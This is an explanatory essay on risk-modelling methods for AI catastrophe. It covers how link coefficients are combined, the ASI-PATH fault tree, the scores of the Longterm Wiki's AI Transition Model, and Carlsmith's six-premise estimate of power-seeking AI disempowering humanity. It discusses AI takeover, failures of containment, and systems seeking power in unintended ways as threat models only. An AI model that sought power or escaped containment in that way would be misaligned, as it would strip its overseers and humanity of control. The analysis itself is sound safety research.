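# Subjective impact estimates and total-risk figures in causal models of AI risk

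## What the numbers on causal links mean and how they are combined

A causal model of AI risk consists of a diagram and an aggregation rule. The diagram's nodes are causes and outcomes, and its arrows, or links, run from each cause to whatever it affects. The model's builder gives each link a number for the strength of the effect. The aggregation rule combines these numbers into one total-risk figure for how likely or how costly the final outcome is, which may be a probability, a score or a sum of money.

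The method comes from engineering. The Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, split a reactor accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and computed the chance of the whole accident. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) takes that study as an example for AI. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now asks developers of the most advanced models to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but it does not define the phrase. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, see no consensus on what it covers. The main obstacle is a lack of data. Catastrophes of the kind these risk models describe have not happened, so most of the numbers on the links are somebody's judgement.

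In an invented example, a criminal uses AI to try to take over a hospital's computer network. One node in the causal diagram is a campaign of AI-written phishing emails meant to trick staff into revealing their passwords. Another is an AI coding tool that searches the hospital's software for unpatched flaws. An arrow runs from each to a third node, the takeover. The analyst writes 0.3 on the phishing arrow and 0.5 on the software arrow. These numbers are not enough to compute a risk, because the diagram doesn't specify what they measure or how to combine them.

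### Kinds of coefficient

The number on a link is its impact coefficient. Often it is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. On this reading 0.3 means that, of ten phishing campaigns like this one, about three would succeed, and anyone with records of enough campaigns could check it. It matters what each probability is conditional on. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, quote a formula that gets this right:

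P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

Each factor is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened, so the product is exact even if the steps are closely related. If the experts had given an unconditional probability for each step, multiplying would be correct only if the steps were independent.

A coefficient can also be a multiplier. If an AI tool increases the number of attacks by half, the number on its link is 1.5, and a baseline is needed to calculate the resulting number of attacks. Multiplying a probability can give a result above 1, which is not a valid probability. For example, tripling 0.5 gives 1.5. Analysts avoid this by multiplying the odds, p / (1 − p), instead. A probability of 0.5 has odds of 1, and tripling those odds gives 3, which converts back to a probability of 0.75.

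Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, works on odds in the same way. The multiplier is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion 2013, a reissue of work from the 1980s) gives an example from a system for diagnosing root disease in apple trees. The expert was 95% sure that cold had stressed trees in the region, but then no reports of cold stress came in. The expert had put the probability of no reports, if the stress was real, at 0.025, which lowers the 95% to 33%. An estimate of 0.1 would lower it only to 67%. The two estimates differ by only 0.075, but the second is four times the first, which makes the multiplier four times as large.

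Some coefficients behave like the weights in a regression and give only the relative influence of each cause. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* describes an algorithm that takes such weights from an expert, along with a small set of full probability distributions, and calculates the remaining distributions. This reduces the expert's fatigue, since an outcome with three causes, each with five possible levels, would otherwise require answering the same question 125 times. If 0.3 and 0.5 are weights, phishing matters three-fifths as much as software flaws, but we can't infer the probability of a takeover from them.

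The last kind is the impact score, a number on an arbitrary scale such as 0 to 100. Touzet and colleagues class the UK's National Risk Register, which rates threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on scales of likelihood and impact, as semi-quantitative because it attaches numbers to judgements that are fundamentally qualitative. Scores can rank things, but adding them up is riskier because the order of the totals can depend on the scale chosen. Suppose one danger has two links scored 50 and 50, and another has links scored 80 and 10. The totals are 100 and 90. If a different analyst, equally entitled to choose a scale, squares every score, the links keep their ranks but the totals become 5,000 and 6,500, which reverses the order of the two dangers. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, object that plain labels such as high, medium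 and low depend on subjective interpretation and are too coarse to register small gains in AI capability.

### Aggregation rules

The table applies four common rules to the hospital's two numbers.

| Rule | Formula | Result for 0.3 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | p₁ × p₂ | 0.15 |
| Noisy-OR | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) | 0.65 |
| Maximum | the larger of p₁ and p₂ | 0.5 |
| Weighted sum | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ | 0.8, with both causes fully present (x₁ = x₂ = 1) |

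Multiplying the numbers is appropriate when every step has to succeed. For example, a criminal might need a stolen password to get into a network and a software flaw to gain control of all of it.

Noisy-OR fits when either route may be enough alone. It multiplies the chances that each route fails, here 0.7 and 0.5, and subtracts the result from 1. Henrion lists two conditions. Each number must be the probability that its cause would produce the effect with all the others absent, and whether one cause is enough must not depend on which others are present. Analysts like the rule because it requires fewer judgements. For n yes-or-no causes, noisy-OR needs n probabilities, while a complete set of conditional probabilities has 2ⁿ entries, so ten causes take 10 judgements instead of 1,024.

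No list of causes is complete, so Henrion adds a base rate for causes the diagram leaves out. In the orchard model, the expert put the chance of late-season growth at 0.1 with none of the listed causes present, 0.6 with one of them, 0.8 with another and 0.9 with both. Given only the first three numbers, noisy-OR produces 0.91 for the last, but for another symptom the largest gap between the formula and the expert was 0.15.

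The same number on an arrow means something different under a noisy-AND. *Intelligent tutoring systems by Bayesian nets with noisy gates* (2024) describes a noisy-AND in which a step always succeeds if its cause is present, and the coefficient is the chance that the step succeeds when the cause is absent. The 0.3 on the phishing arrow would then be the chance that the criminal gets past that step without phishing.

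Taking the maximum suits effects that come in degrees. Henrion used it for damage to root tissue, rated from none to severe, and set the damage to the worst level that any single disorder would produce. This cut the number of judgements from 54 to 10. *Parameter Adjustment in Bayes Networks. The generalized noisy OR-gate* (2013) proposes the name MAX-gate for the rule. Because three causes of moderate damage still produce only moderate damage, the rule doesn't suit a model in which several moderate AI harms could compound into a severe one.

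A weighted sum multiplies the strength of each cause, x, by its weight, w, and adds the results. For rare events, it gives nearly the same answer as noisy-OR. For example, 0.003 and 0.005 combine to 0.008 under a weighted sum and 0.007985 under noisy-OR. With larger numbers, the sum can exceed 1 and so can't be a probability, as when three causes at 0.5 add up to 1.5. Touzet and colleagues reject adding up separate failure probabilities on broader grounds, because safety is a property of the whole system and its parts interact.

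Choosing among the rules that give 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8 is largely a claim about how often the two routes work in the same case. If either route is enough for a takeover and nobody knows how the two are related, the probability can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8. It is 0.5 if phishing only works in cases where the software attack also works, 0.65 if the two are independent, and 0.8 if they never work in the same case. If the criminal needs both routes, the range is 0 to 0.3, and independence gives 0.15.

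For AI the overlap is probably large. Jackson and colleagues observe in their workshop paper that most current models assume independence, usually without justification, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Such correlations raise the chance that all steps of a chain succeed, so a product of unconditional probabilities tends to be too low. Modelling the correlations explicitly takes a lot of work, because five parameters form ten pairs and ten form forty-five.

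To express risk as a loss, analysts use a product of a different kind:

expected annual loss = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Factor Analysis of Information Risk, an established method for estimating cyber risk in money, uses this logic. If criminals attack hospitals of this kind 40 times a year and each takeover costs $2 million, the expected loss is $12 million a year when a takeover requires both routes and $52 million when either one is enough. These are long-run averages, and a single year could have no takeovers or many.

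### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

Most models that output probabilities build on one of two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from a single unwanted outcome, called the top event, and branches down to the failures that could cause it. Each branching point is a logic gate. An AND gate requires all the events below it to occur, while an OR gate requires at least one.

A Bayesian network is more flexible. Each node has a set of possible states, and a table gives the probability of each state for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. In the hospital example, the analyst could enter a takeover probability of 0.02 with neither attack, 0.3 with phishing alone, 0.5 with the software attack alone and 0.9 with both, if they think a stolen password makes a flaw much easier to exploit. None of the four rules would have produced 0.9 for the combined attacks. The analyst can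 also update the network with evidence. If a test shows that the AI tool finds flaws more often than expected, the probabilities of all connected nodes change. However, the tables grow exponentially with the number of causes, and the arrows may not form a loop, which makes it hard to show attackers and defenders adapting to each other. In the paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues treat drawing the network and filling in its probabilities as separate steps.

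Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, took only the first of these steps. Their subject is AI that far exceeds humans in all respects, and the route they consider begins with a "seed AI" able to improve itself again and again. Catastrophe sits at the top of their fault tree, which they call ASI-PATH. It requires that the superintelligence gain enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and that it then act unsafely. Six conditions lie underneath, all joined by AND:

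- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
- humans create a seed AI;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Other arrows lead from decisions, such as setting up review boards for risky research, to the events those decisions might influence. Each node is either true or false. Barrett and Baum thought the quantities were too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

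A year later, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) estimated the six probabilities and multiplied them together in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They set three of them to 1 for convenience and based the others on the published arguments of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who thinks control of such an AI would be hard, and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who is more optimistic. Bostrom's arguments gave 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.51. Goertzel's gave 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. Baum and colleagues then combined the two, weighting each argument by how strong they found it, and got about 0.25. They call the estimates illustrative, made with little effort and possibly wrong by orders of magnitude, and they suspect that 0.25 is too high, partly because a seed AI may never exist.

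Multiplying the six probabilities also requires that the events be independent, or that each probability take the earlier events as given. Baum and colleagues justify the multiplication by pointing out that all the gates are ANDs, which is not enough. Their own discussion of confinement describes one way the events could be linked. Cutting an AI off from the outside world makes containment less likely to fail, but it may also deprive the AI of the human contact from which it could learn safe goals. If confinement lowered the probability of containment failure from 0.5 to 0.4 and raised the probability of unsafe goals from 0.4 to 0.5, the total would not change.

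### Three averages

When several people estimate the same quantity, a modeller usually has to combine their estimates into one number. Suppose three experts put the probability of an event at 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5.

The arithmetic mean of the three estimates (0.01, 0.2 and 0.5) is about 0.24, and the median is 0.2. To find the geometric mean of odds, the modeller converts each estimate to odds (0.0101, 0.25 and 1), multiplies them and takes the cube root, which gives 0.136. This converts back to a probability of 0.12. The highest result is about twice the lowest, although all three methods use the same estimates.

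If the lowest expert's estimate falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the arithmetic mean barely changes and the median stays the same, but the geometric mean of odds drops to 0.03. Whether this sensitivity is desirable depends on how seriously one takes the difference between those two estimates. Henrion's remarks on errors in judged probabilities lend some support to taking it seriously, since he finds it more reasonable to treat vagueness as uniform in log-odds than in probability. He also warns that an estimate of 0 can have a drastically different effect from 0.01. In a geometric mean, a single 0 makes the result 0 regardless of the other estimates.

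The combined estimate also depends on when the averaging is done. The mean of the Bostrom and Goertzel totals is 0.31, but averaging each of their three disputed probabilities first and then multiplying gives 0.26.

### Uncertain inputs and uncertain structure

A modeller who is unsure whether to give a link 0.3 or 0.4 is uncertain about an input, and can express this by replacing the single number with a range or a probability distribution. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which nodes and links belong in the diagram and which rule should combine them. Better estimates of the inputs do not reduce structural uncertainty.

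Barrett and Baum included this kind of doubt in their tree. One section covers four types of safety measure that designers could build into a seed AI, including safe goals and goals that stay stable as the AI changes itself. They did not know whether any one measure would be enough or whether all four were necessary, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". The choice of gate can greatly change the probability that safety fails. If each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing, that probability is about 0.06 when one working measure is enough and about 0.94 when all four must work.

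Jackson and colleagues warn in the workshop paper that such choices come before any estimate and are hard to revisit later. They find no agreement on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk, and workshop participants leaned towards keeping several models and comparing the results.

Sensitivity analysis shows how much the total changes when an input varies within the range that a reasonable judge could defend, and which inputs change it most. The analyst can also test the structure by changing a gate, a link or the aggregation rule and recalculating the total.

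## The AI Transition Model and its impact scores from 0 to 100

The AI Transition Model is a causal model on the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work about the long-run effects of advanced AI. It starts from seven root factors, including AI ownership (who controls the technology), AI uses, and transition turbulence (how disruptive the shift to advanced AI is). These lead to three scenarios, which are AI takeover, human-caused catastrophe, and long-term lock-in, in which AI makes a set of values or a power structure permanent. The scenarios lead to two outcomes, existential catastrophe and the long-term trajectory of the world. Each factor has an impact score from 0 to 100 for each scenario, which makes a grid of 21 scores. An arrow beside each score shows whether the factor makes the scenario more likely, makes it less likely, or has a mixed effect.

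The wiki was built by Ozzie Gooen, who leads the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a forecasting nonprofit. The Foresight Institute's profile page, *Ozzie Gooen*, describes the wiki as Gooen's main current project. Language models wrote all of the wiki, mostly through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A percentage or grade without a citation may well be a guess by Claude. The project is still experimental, and Gooen may later convert its better models to a format like Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with uncertain quantities.

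The grid has no source for its scores, no definition of their scale and no rule for combining them. The sentence introducing it gives only the range and the direction of each effect, so a score of 45 could be a probability, a change in percentage points, a share of all the causes of a scenario or a rough rank. The Longterm Wiki's pages on single scenarios don't clarify what the scores mean. *Long-term Lock-in*, for example, has 112 words, no footnotes and no external links, and a software component inserts its scores under the heading "Model Estimates".

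The same page describes lock-in as "not inherently negative", since good institutions could become permanent as well as bad ones. A factor with a high lock-in score might therefore make the future better or worse. Adding the lock-in column to the other two would mix harms with possible benefits, so a total-risk figure would also require a judgement about which kind of lock-in is more likely. The 21 scores only cover links as far as the scenarios, so a figure for existential catastrophe would need numbers for the links that follow too.

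### One score with two labels

A separate data file on the site labels links as strong, medium or weak. Two links that both score 45 in the grid have different labels in this file. The link from AI ownership to human-caused catastrophe is labeled "weak", and the link from transition turbulence to AI takeover is labeled "medium".

A fixed cut-off between weak and medium can't explain both labels, because it would give two links with the same score the same label. Perhaps Claude or Gooen produced the scores and the labels at different times without checking them against each other. The labels might also be relative, so that 45 is weak compared with the other causes of human-caused catastrophe but medium compared with those of takeover. In that case, readers can't use the labels to compare scenarios.

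The mismatch would matter less if the scores had a unit, because someone could then use evidence on how much AI ownership affects the risk of catastrophe to correct whichever entry was wrong. Without a unit, evidence can't show that either the score of 45 or "weak" is wrong.

### What happens when the scores are added

A reader may be tempted to add up the wiki's scores to see which scenario is more likely under the model. The wiki does not do this, and the sums below are only an illustration. In them, a score is positive if the factor makes the scenario more likely and negative if it makes it less likely, and the mixed links are handled in three ways.

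| Treatment of mixed links | AI takeover | Human-caused catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 230 | 180 |
| All counted as raising the scenario | 270 | 280 |
| All counted as lowering the scenario | 190 | 80 |

If the mixed links are left out, takeover's total is 50 points higher than that of human-caused catastrophe. If they are all counted as positive, human-caused catastrophe is 10 points ahead, because its mixed links total 100 and takeover's total only 40. An analyst could also count the mixed links as positive in one column and negative in the other. The largest lead for human-caused catastrophe is then 280 to 190, and the largest lead for takeover is 270 to 80.

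Dividing the first row by seven gives average scores of about 33 and 26. Nothing in the grid supports reading an average score of 33 as a 33% chance of takeover, although the scores look like percentages.

The sums also depend on how finely the diagram divides its causes. Suppose a factor has a score of 50 for raising human-caused catastrophe, and an analyst splits it into two, such as ownership by companies and ownership by governments, giving each half the original score. The split would add 50 to the total and erase the gap in the first row, although nothing about the world had changed. A probability model partly protects against this, because the analyst has to estimate how likely each half is and how the two overlap.

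People's judgements may also shift with the number of arrows in a diagram. Stephan, Engelmann and Waldmann (2023) found that people tend to think of a continuous cause as something like a limited supply of fluid flowing through pipes. The more effects the cause had, the weaker they expected each link to be. This happened when causes and effects varied by degree, but not when both were simply present or absent. The result also depended on how much capacity people assumed the cause had. Every root factor in the AI Transition Model has three links, and most of the factors vary by degree, so a person scoring the grid might lower all the existing scores after adding a fourth scenario. A language model may have produced the scores, however, so the experiments are only suggestive here.

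### Anchoring the scale

The simplest way to give a score meaning is to tie points on the scale to something observable. The University of Massachusetts' *FY 26 Likelihood Rating Scale* (2023) does this for the university's risks. "High" means a probability above 75%, or more than two occurrences a year. "Medium" means 50 to 75%, or one to two a year, and "low" means 25 to 50%, or once every two to five years. Everything rarer is "negligible". Two people who disagree about a rating can at least look up how often the event has happened.

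Even this scale is not fully consistent. If its probabilities are annual and events occur independently at a steady rate, something that happens once every five years on average has an 18% chance of happening in any given year, which makes it "low" by rate but "negligible" by probability. The bands are also too wide for catastrophes. The 10% chance of disaster from superintelligence that Baum and colleagues drew from Goertzel's arguments would fall in the same band as a one-in-a-million chance.

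An anchor for a causal link, unlike one for an event, has to specify how far the cause moves. *Our approach is minimalist* (Causal Map, 2026) gives the example of anger and shouting. When anger goes from 0 to 1, the link is strong if shouting rises strongly too, and weak if shouting stays around 0.2. For the grid, a workable definition might be that a score of 45 adds 4.5 percentage points to the probability of takeover when transition turbulence goes from mild to severe. "Mild" and "severe" would also need to be described, as would the state of the other six factors.

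The Causal Map team, which maps causal claims, prefers not to record the strength of links. One reason is that measuring a change in size often requires an arbitrary choice about whether to use a logarithmic scale. Negative values are a bigger problem because it is unclear, for example, what a link from high temperatures to crop failures implies about a fall in temperature. The AI Transition Model has this problem in its mixed links, where a single score covers effects that go in opposite directions.

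### Cross-impact analysis

Forecasters have had a method for turning tables of this kind into probabilities since the 1960s. In *Initial Experiments with the Cross-Impact Matrix Method of Forecasting* (1968), Theodore Gordon and H. Hayward began with an initial probability for each of a set of events. They then estimated how the occurrence of each event would change the probabilities of the others. If we leave out a term for the time between events, their update rule is:

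P′ = P + k × S × P × (1 − P)

Here P is the old probability of an event and P′ is the new one. S is the strength of the impact, from 0 to 1, and k is +1 if the impact makes the event more likely and −1 if less likely. The last part, P × (1 − P), keeps the result between 0 and 1.

To run the analysis, a computer picks an event at random and uses that event's current probability to determine whether it happens. If it does, the rule changes the probabilities of the remaining events. The computer repeats this until every event has been simulated, then starts again from the initial probabilities. After thousands of runs, the share of runs in which an event happened is its revised probability. This is an early use of Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random inputs many times to show the spread of results.

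Suppose the initial probability of a takeover is 20% and severe turbulence has an impact of 0.45 on it. The rule raises the probability to 27.2%, or lowers it to 12.8% if the sign is negative. The largest possible impact, 1, would raise it only to 36%. The rule gives a score of 45 a definite effect, but both the score for turbulence and the shape of the rule are still judgements. Later versions of the method often use multipliers on the odds instead.

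Numbers with a unit can also contradict each other, which helps reveal mistakes. If the overall probability of takeover is 20% and the probability of turbulence is 90%, the probability of takeover given turbulence can't be more than 0.2 / 0.9, or about 22%. An estimate of 27.2% would mean that at least one of the three numbers is wrong. Gordon and Hayward's procedure doesn't enforce this check, but an analyst can run it on any set of probabilities. There is no equivalent check for the 21 scores in the grid.

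### Fuzzy cognitive maps

Cross-impact analysis deals with events that either happen or don't. Bart Kosko's *Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (1986) introduced a method for causes that come in degrees, which suits factors such as AI ownership better. Each node has an activation level, often between 0 and 1, and each link has a weight between −1 and 1. A common form of the update rule is:

new level of a node = f(sum of weight × current level, over all its causes)

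The function f squeezes the sum into the allowed range. It is often the logistic function, f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λx)), where a larger λ makes the curve steeper. The computer applies the rule to every node repeatedly until the levels stop changing, although some maps cycle or never settle. Because the levels update in steps, the links can form loops, which a Bayesian network does not allow. For example, a map could include an arms race, in which each side's spending raises the other's.

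Dividing the scores in the grid by 100 would turn them into weights. With all seven factors fully active and the mixed links left out, the weights sum to 2.30 for takeover and 1.80 for human-caused catastrophe. The logistic function converts these sums to levels of 0.91 and 0.86 if λ is 1, or 0.999 and 0.996 if λ is 3. With no factor active, both levels are 0.5, because the logistic function of zero is 0.5. Reading the levels as probabilities would therefore give takeover a 50% chance even when none of its causes is present.

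Analysts normally use such maps to compare runs. If the link from turbulence is treated as raising takeover, switching turbulence off lowers the takeover level from 0.91 to 0.86 when λ is 1. The sign of the link determines the direction, but the size of the change depends on λ, which doesn't correspond to anything measurable. The squeezing function always gives the larger level to the larger sum, so it doesn't change how the two scenarios rank. Their order still depends on how the mixed links are treated, as in the table.

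### Weights and actual influence

Research on composite indicators gives reason to doubt that a factor with a score of 80 in the grid matters twice as much as one with a score of 40, although readers will probably assume it does. A composite indicator combines several measures into one index, usually by a weighted sum. The Human Development Index, for example, combines health, education and income. *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?* (2013), by Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli, examined several of these indices, including two league tables of universities. It compared each variable's nominal weight, as published by the index's developers, with its actual influence on the index.

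They measured influence by how much of the variation in the index a variable can account for alone:

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

In this formula, y is the index, xᵢ is one of its variables, and E[y | xᵢ] is the average value of the index among cases with the same value of xᵢ. Sᵢ is close to 1 if that average changes a great deal as xᵢ changes, and close to 0 if it hardly changes.

Nominal weights hardly ever matched influence, partly because some variables differ more between cases than others. Suppose an index has two independent variables, each with a weight of 0.5, and their standard deviations are 10 and 30. Their contributions to the variance are in the ratio 1 to 9, so the second variable accounts for 90% of the variance even though the weights are equal. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would give both variables the same influence.

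Correlation between variables is harder to correct for. A variable with a small weight can have a large influence if it moves together with variables with large weights. Paruolo and colleagues found that correlations often made it impossible to give the variables their declared importance, whatever non-negative weights the developers chose.

The AI Transition Model has scores for its links but no estimates of how much its factors could vary, so a reader can't work out which factor matters most. Suppose AI ownership has a score of 45 but is almost certain to remain concentrated in a few companies. It would then account for little of the difference between good and bad futures. A factor with a score of 20 but a wide range of possible outcomes might account for much more. If turbulence and ownership tend to change together, the importance of each also depends on the score of the other.

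### Multiplying and averaging ranks

Risk matrices raise a related problem. A risk matrix is a table that gives each combination of likelihood and severity a rating, such as low or high. Many organisations turn the categories into numbers and multiply them. EGI, a European federation of computing centres, assesses changes to its services using its *Risk Rating Criteria*, which multiply a likelihood from 1 to 4 by an impact from 1 to 4. A very likely event with minimal impact scores 4 (4 × 1), and so does an event that "may occur at some time" and would disrupt a local service for less than a week (2 × 2).

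Whether these two events deserve the same score depends on how much each step in the ratings represents. If each step up on either scale means ten times as much, the event rated 4 and 1 has ten times the expected harm of the one rated 2 and 2. On a scale like that, the ratings should be added, because they act as exponents, and adding exponents multiplies the underlying quantities. EGI's descriptions, such as "strong possibility" and "very likely", don't show which kind of scale it is.

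Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than a tenth, because very different risks end up in the same cell. A matrix can also give the higher rating to the smaller risk. Suppose a matrix splits both scales, probability and severity, at 0.5. A hazard with a probability of 0.55 and a severity of 0.1 is rated medium, because one value is high and the other low. A hazard with 0.4 on both scales is rated low, but its expected harm is 0.16, almost three times the first hazard's 0.055.

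Cox showed that mistakes like this become common when more severe hazards are less likely, and that a matrix can then do worse than choosing at random. AI risks plausibly follow that pattern, since catastrophes are rarer than everyday failures.

Averaging ordered categories makes the same assumption about distance. *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart from the research group MIT FutureTech, uses the probabilities that experts gave to five levels of harm from AI, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). In its example, the probabilities are 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the average severity is 2.55. A risk certain to cause "substantial" harm (level 3) would have a higher average. But if each level is ten times as bad as the one below, with values from 1 to 10,000, the example has the higher expected harm, about 683 against 100. The 5% chance of catastrophe accounts for about a tenth of the average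 on the first scale and almost three-quarters on the second.

### What impact scores are good for

The lack of data is still a reason to use scores. *Assess the likelihood of risks happening*, New Zealand government guidance on information systems from Digital.govt.nz, tells organisations to use data on past frequency where they exist and otherwise to assess likelihood qualitatively with the people involved. It warns that a lack of frequency data does not mean a risk is unlikely. A model that included only links with good data would leave out most of what could go wrong with advanced AI.

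Scores are also quick to assign. A group can fill in 21 cells in an afternoon, and a language model can do it in minutes. A basic page on the Longterm Wiki costs $3 to $6 to produce. Estimating 21 conditional probabilities would take longer, because the experts would first have to agree on what counts as a takeover and what state to assume for the other factors.

Filling in a grid also makes assumptions explicit. Someone who thinks AI ownership has no bearing on human-caused catastrophe can object to the 45 in that cell. In a written argument, the same assumption might never appear as a separate claim. Whether 45 is accurate matters little for this purpose, as long as it leads people to debate the link.

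Scores can help analysts choose which links to study, provided the choice doesn't depend on the spacing of the scale. When two scenarios have the same number of links and every link raises the risk, an analyst can test this by sorting each scenario's scores from highest to lowest and comparing them in order. If one scenario is at least as high in every position, its total will be at least as high on any scale that keeps the links in the same order. For example, scores of 80 and 50 pass this test against 60 and 40, but scores of 80 and 10 fail it against 50 and 50, so an analyst shouldn't rank those last two scenarios.

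In the AI Transition Model, only the mixed links can reverse the order of takeover and human-caused catastrophe, so they are the obvious place to begin. An analyst could split each one into two links, one for how the factor makes the scenario more likely and one for how it makes it less likely, and then ask experts for a probability on each. Human-caused catastrophe should come first because its mixed links have 100 points of unsettled score, compared with 40 for takeover.

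## Carlsmith's product of six conditional probabilities

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability that AI systems seize power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. His model multiplies six conditional probabilities to get the total risk, whereas the scores in the AI Transition Model have no unit and no rule for combining them.

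The model concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, named for advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. Such systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They make plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to predict what gaining power over humans would achieve. The danger is that faulty objectives lead them to seek power in ways nobody intended.

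### The premises and their values

| | Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
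| 4 | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the total to 5%. His estimate for premise 1 rests on his own forecast and on earlier Open Philanthropy work, and he invites readers to substitute their own. The 20% chance that premise 2 is false mostly covers worlds where collections of specialised tools do the work, so nobody needs an APS system. He gives premise 3 only 40% because a system needs to be safe just in the situations it actually encounters, and because testing may expose many dangerous systems before anyone deploys them. On premise 5, he points out that $1 trillion is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far less than the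 loss of all human power. He admits he hasn't thought much about premise 6.

Carlsmith calls the numbers unstable. When he used low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to above 10%, but the report still shows the 2021 values, so readers can't see which premises changed. Premise 1 can't explain the whole rise, because raising it to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged gives only 7.9%. Premise 5 is a likelier candidate. Carlsmith said he was thinking of revising it in a reply to Soares (2021), *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, since a world with a trillion dollars of damage may already be close to losing control entirely. Doubling premise 5 to 80% would by itself bring the total to 10.3%.

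Premise 1 looks more likely now than in 2021. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites a median forecast of 2032 on the prediction site Metaculus for AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. Carlsmith's premise is easier to meet because it requires AI to outperform humans only at some powerful set of tasks.

### What a conditional estimate demands

To estimate premise 5, a person has to imagine a world in which the first four premises are true. In that world, companies had strong reasons to build APS systems and built them, safe versions were much harder to make, and unsafe ones have already done a trillion dollars of damage. The person then estimates how often people in such a world would go on to lose control completely.

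The simplest mistake is to give a premise its unconditional probability instead of its probability given the earlier premises. Under Carlsmith's estimates, disempowerment (premise 5) has a 40% probability given the first four premises, but an unconditional probability of 5.4%. An estimator who used 5.4% in the product would discount for the first four premises twice, lowering the total from 5.1% to 0.7%.

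A forecaster can also assume the earlier premises are true without updating on them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is bad at managing AI. If it is, each of three successive steps towards disaster has a probability of 0.9, and if it isn't, each has a probability of 0.2. The first step should get 0.55, the average of the two. Using 0.55 for all three gives a total of 0.17. But each step that happens is evidence that the world is bad at managing AI, so the second step should get 0.77 and the third 0.87. The correct total is 0.37, more than twice as high.

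Earlier premises can also make later ones less likely. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the US to cut back on nuclear power, and Carlsmith thinks AI disasters could trigger recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans. An estimator who ignored the trillion-dollar disaster in premise 4 would miss that reaction and might give premise 5 too high a probability.

### The reviewers' estimates

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own estimates, and Carlsmith published 12 of the responses in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The foundation also paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to put the questions to 21 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. The superforecasters answered alone in September 2022, then discussed the questions and revised their answers in May 2023. The table gives all the estimates in percent. The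 last column is each reviewer's overall estimate, which doesn't always equal the product of the six probabilities.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | over 77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
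| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99 | 50 | none | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
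| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The highest total is more than three million times the lowest. Most of that gap comes from Thorstad's estimates for premises 3 and 5. Without the totals from Thorstad and the second anonymous reviewer, who may have misread premise 6, the range is 0.4% to over 77%.

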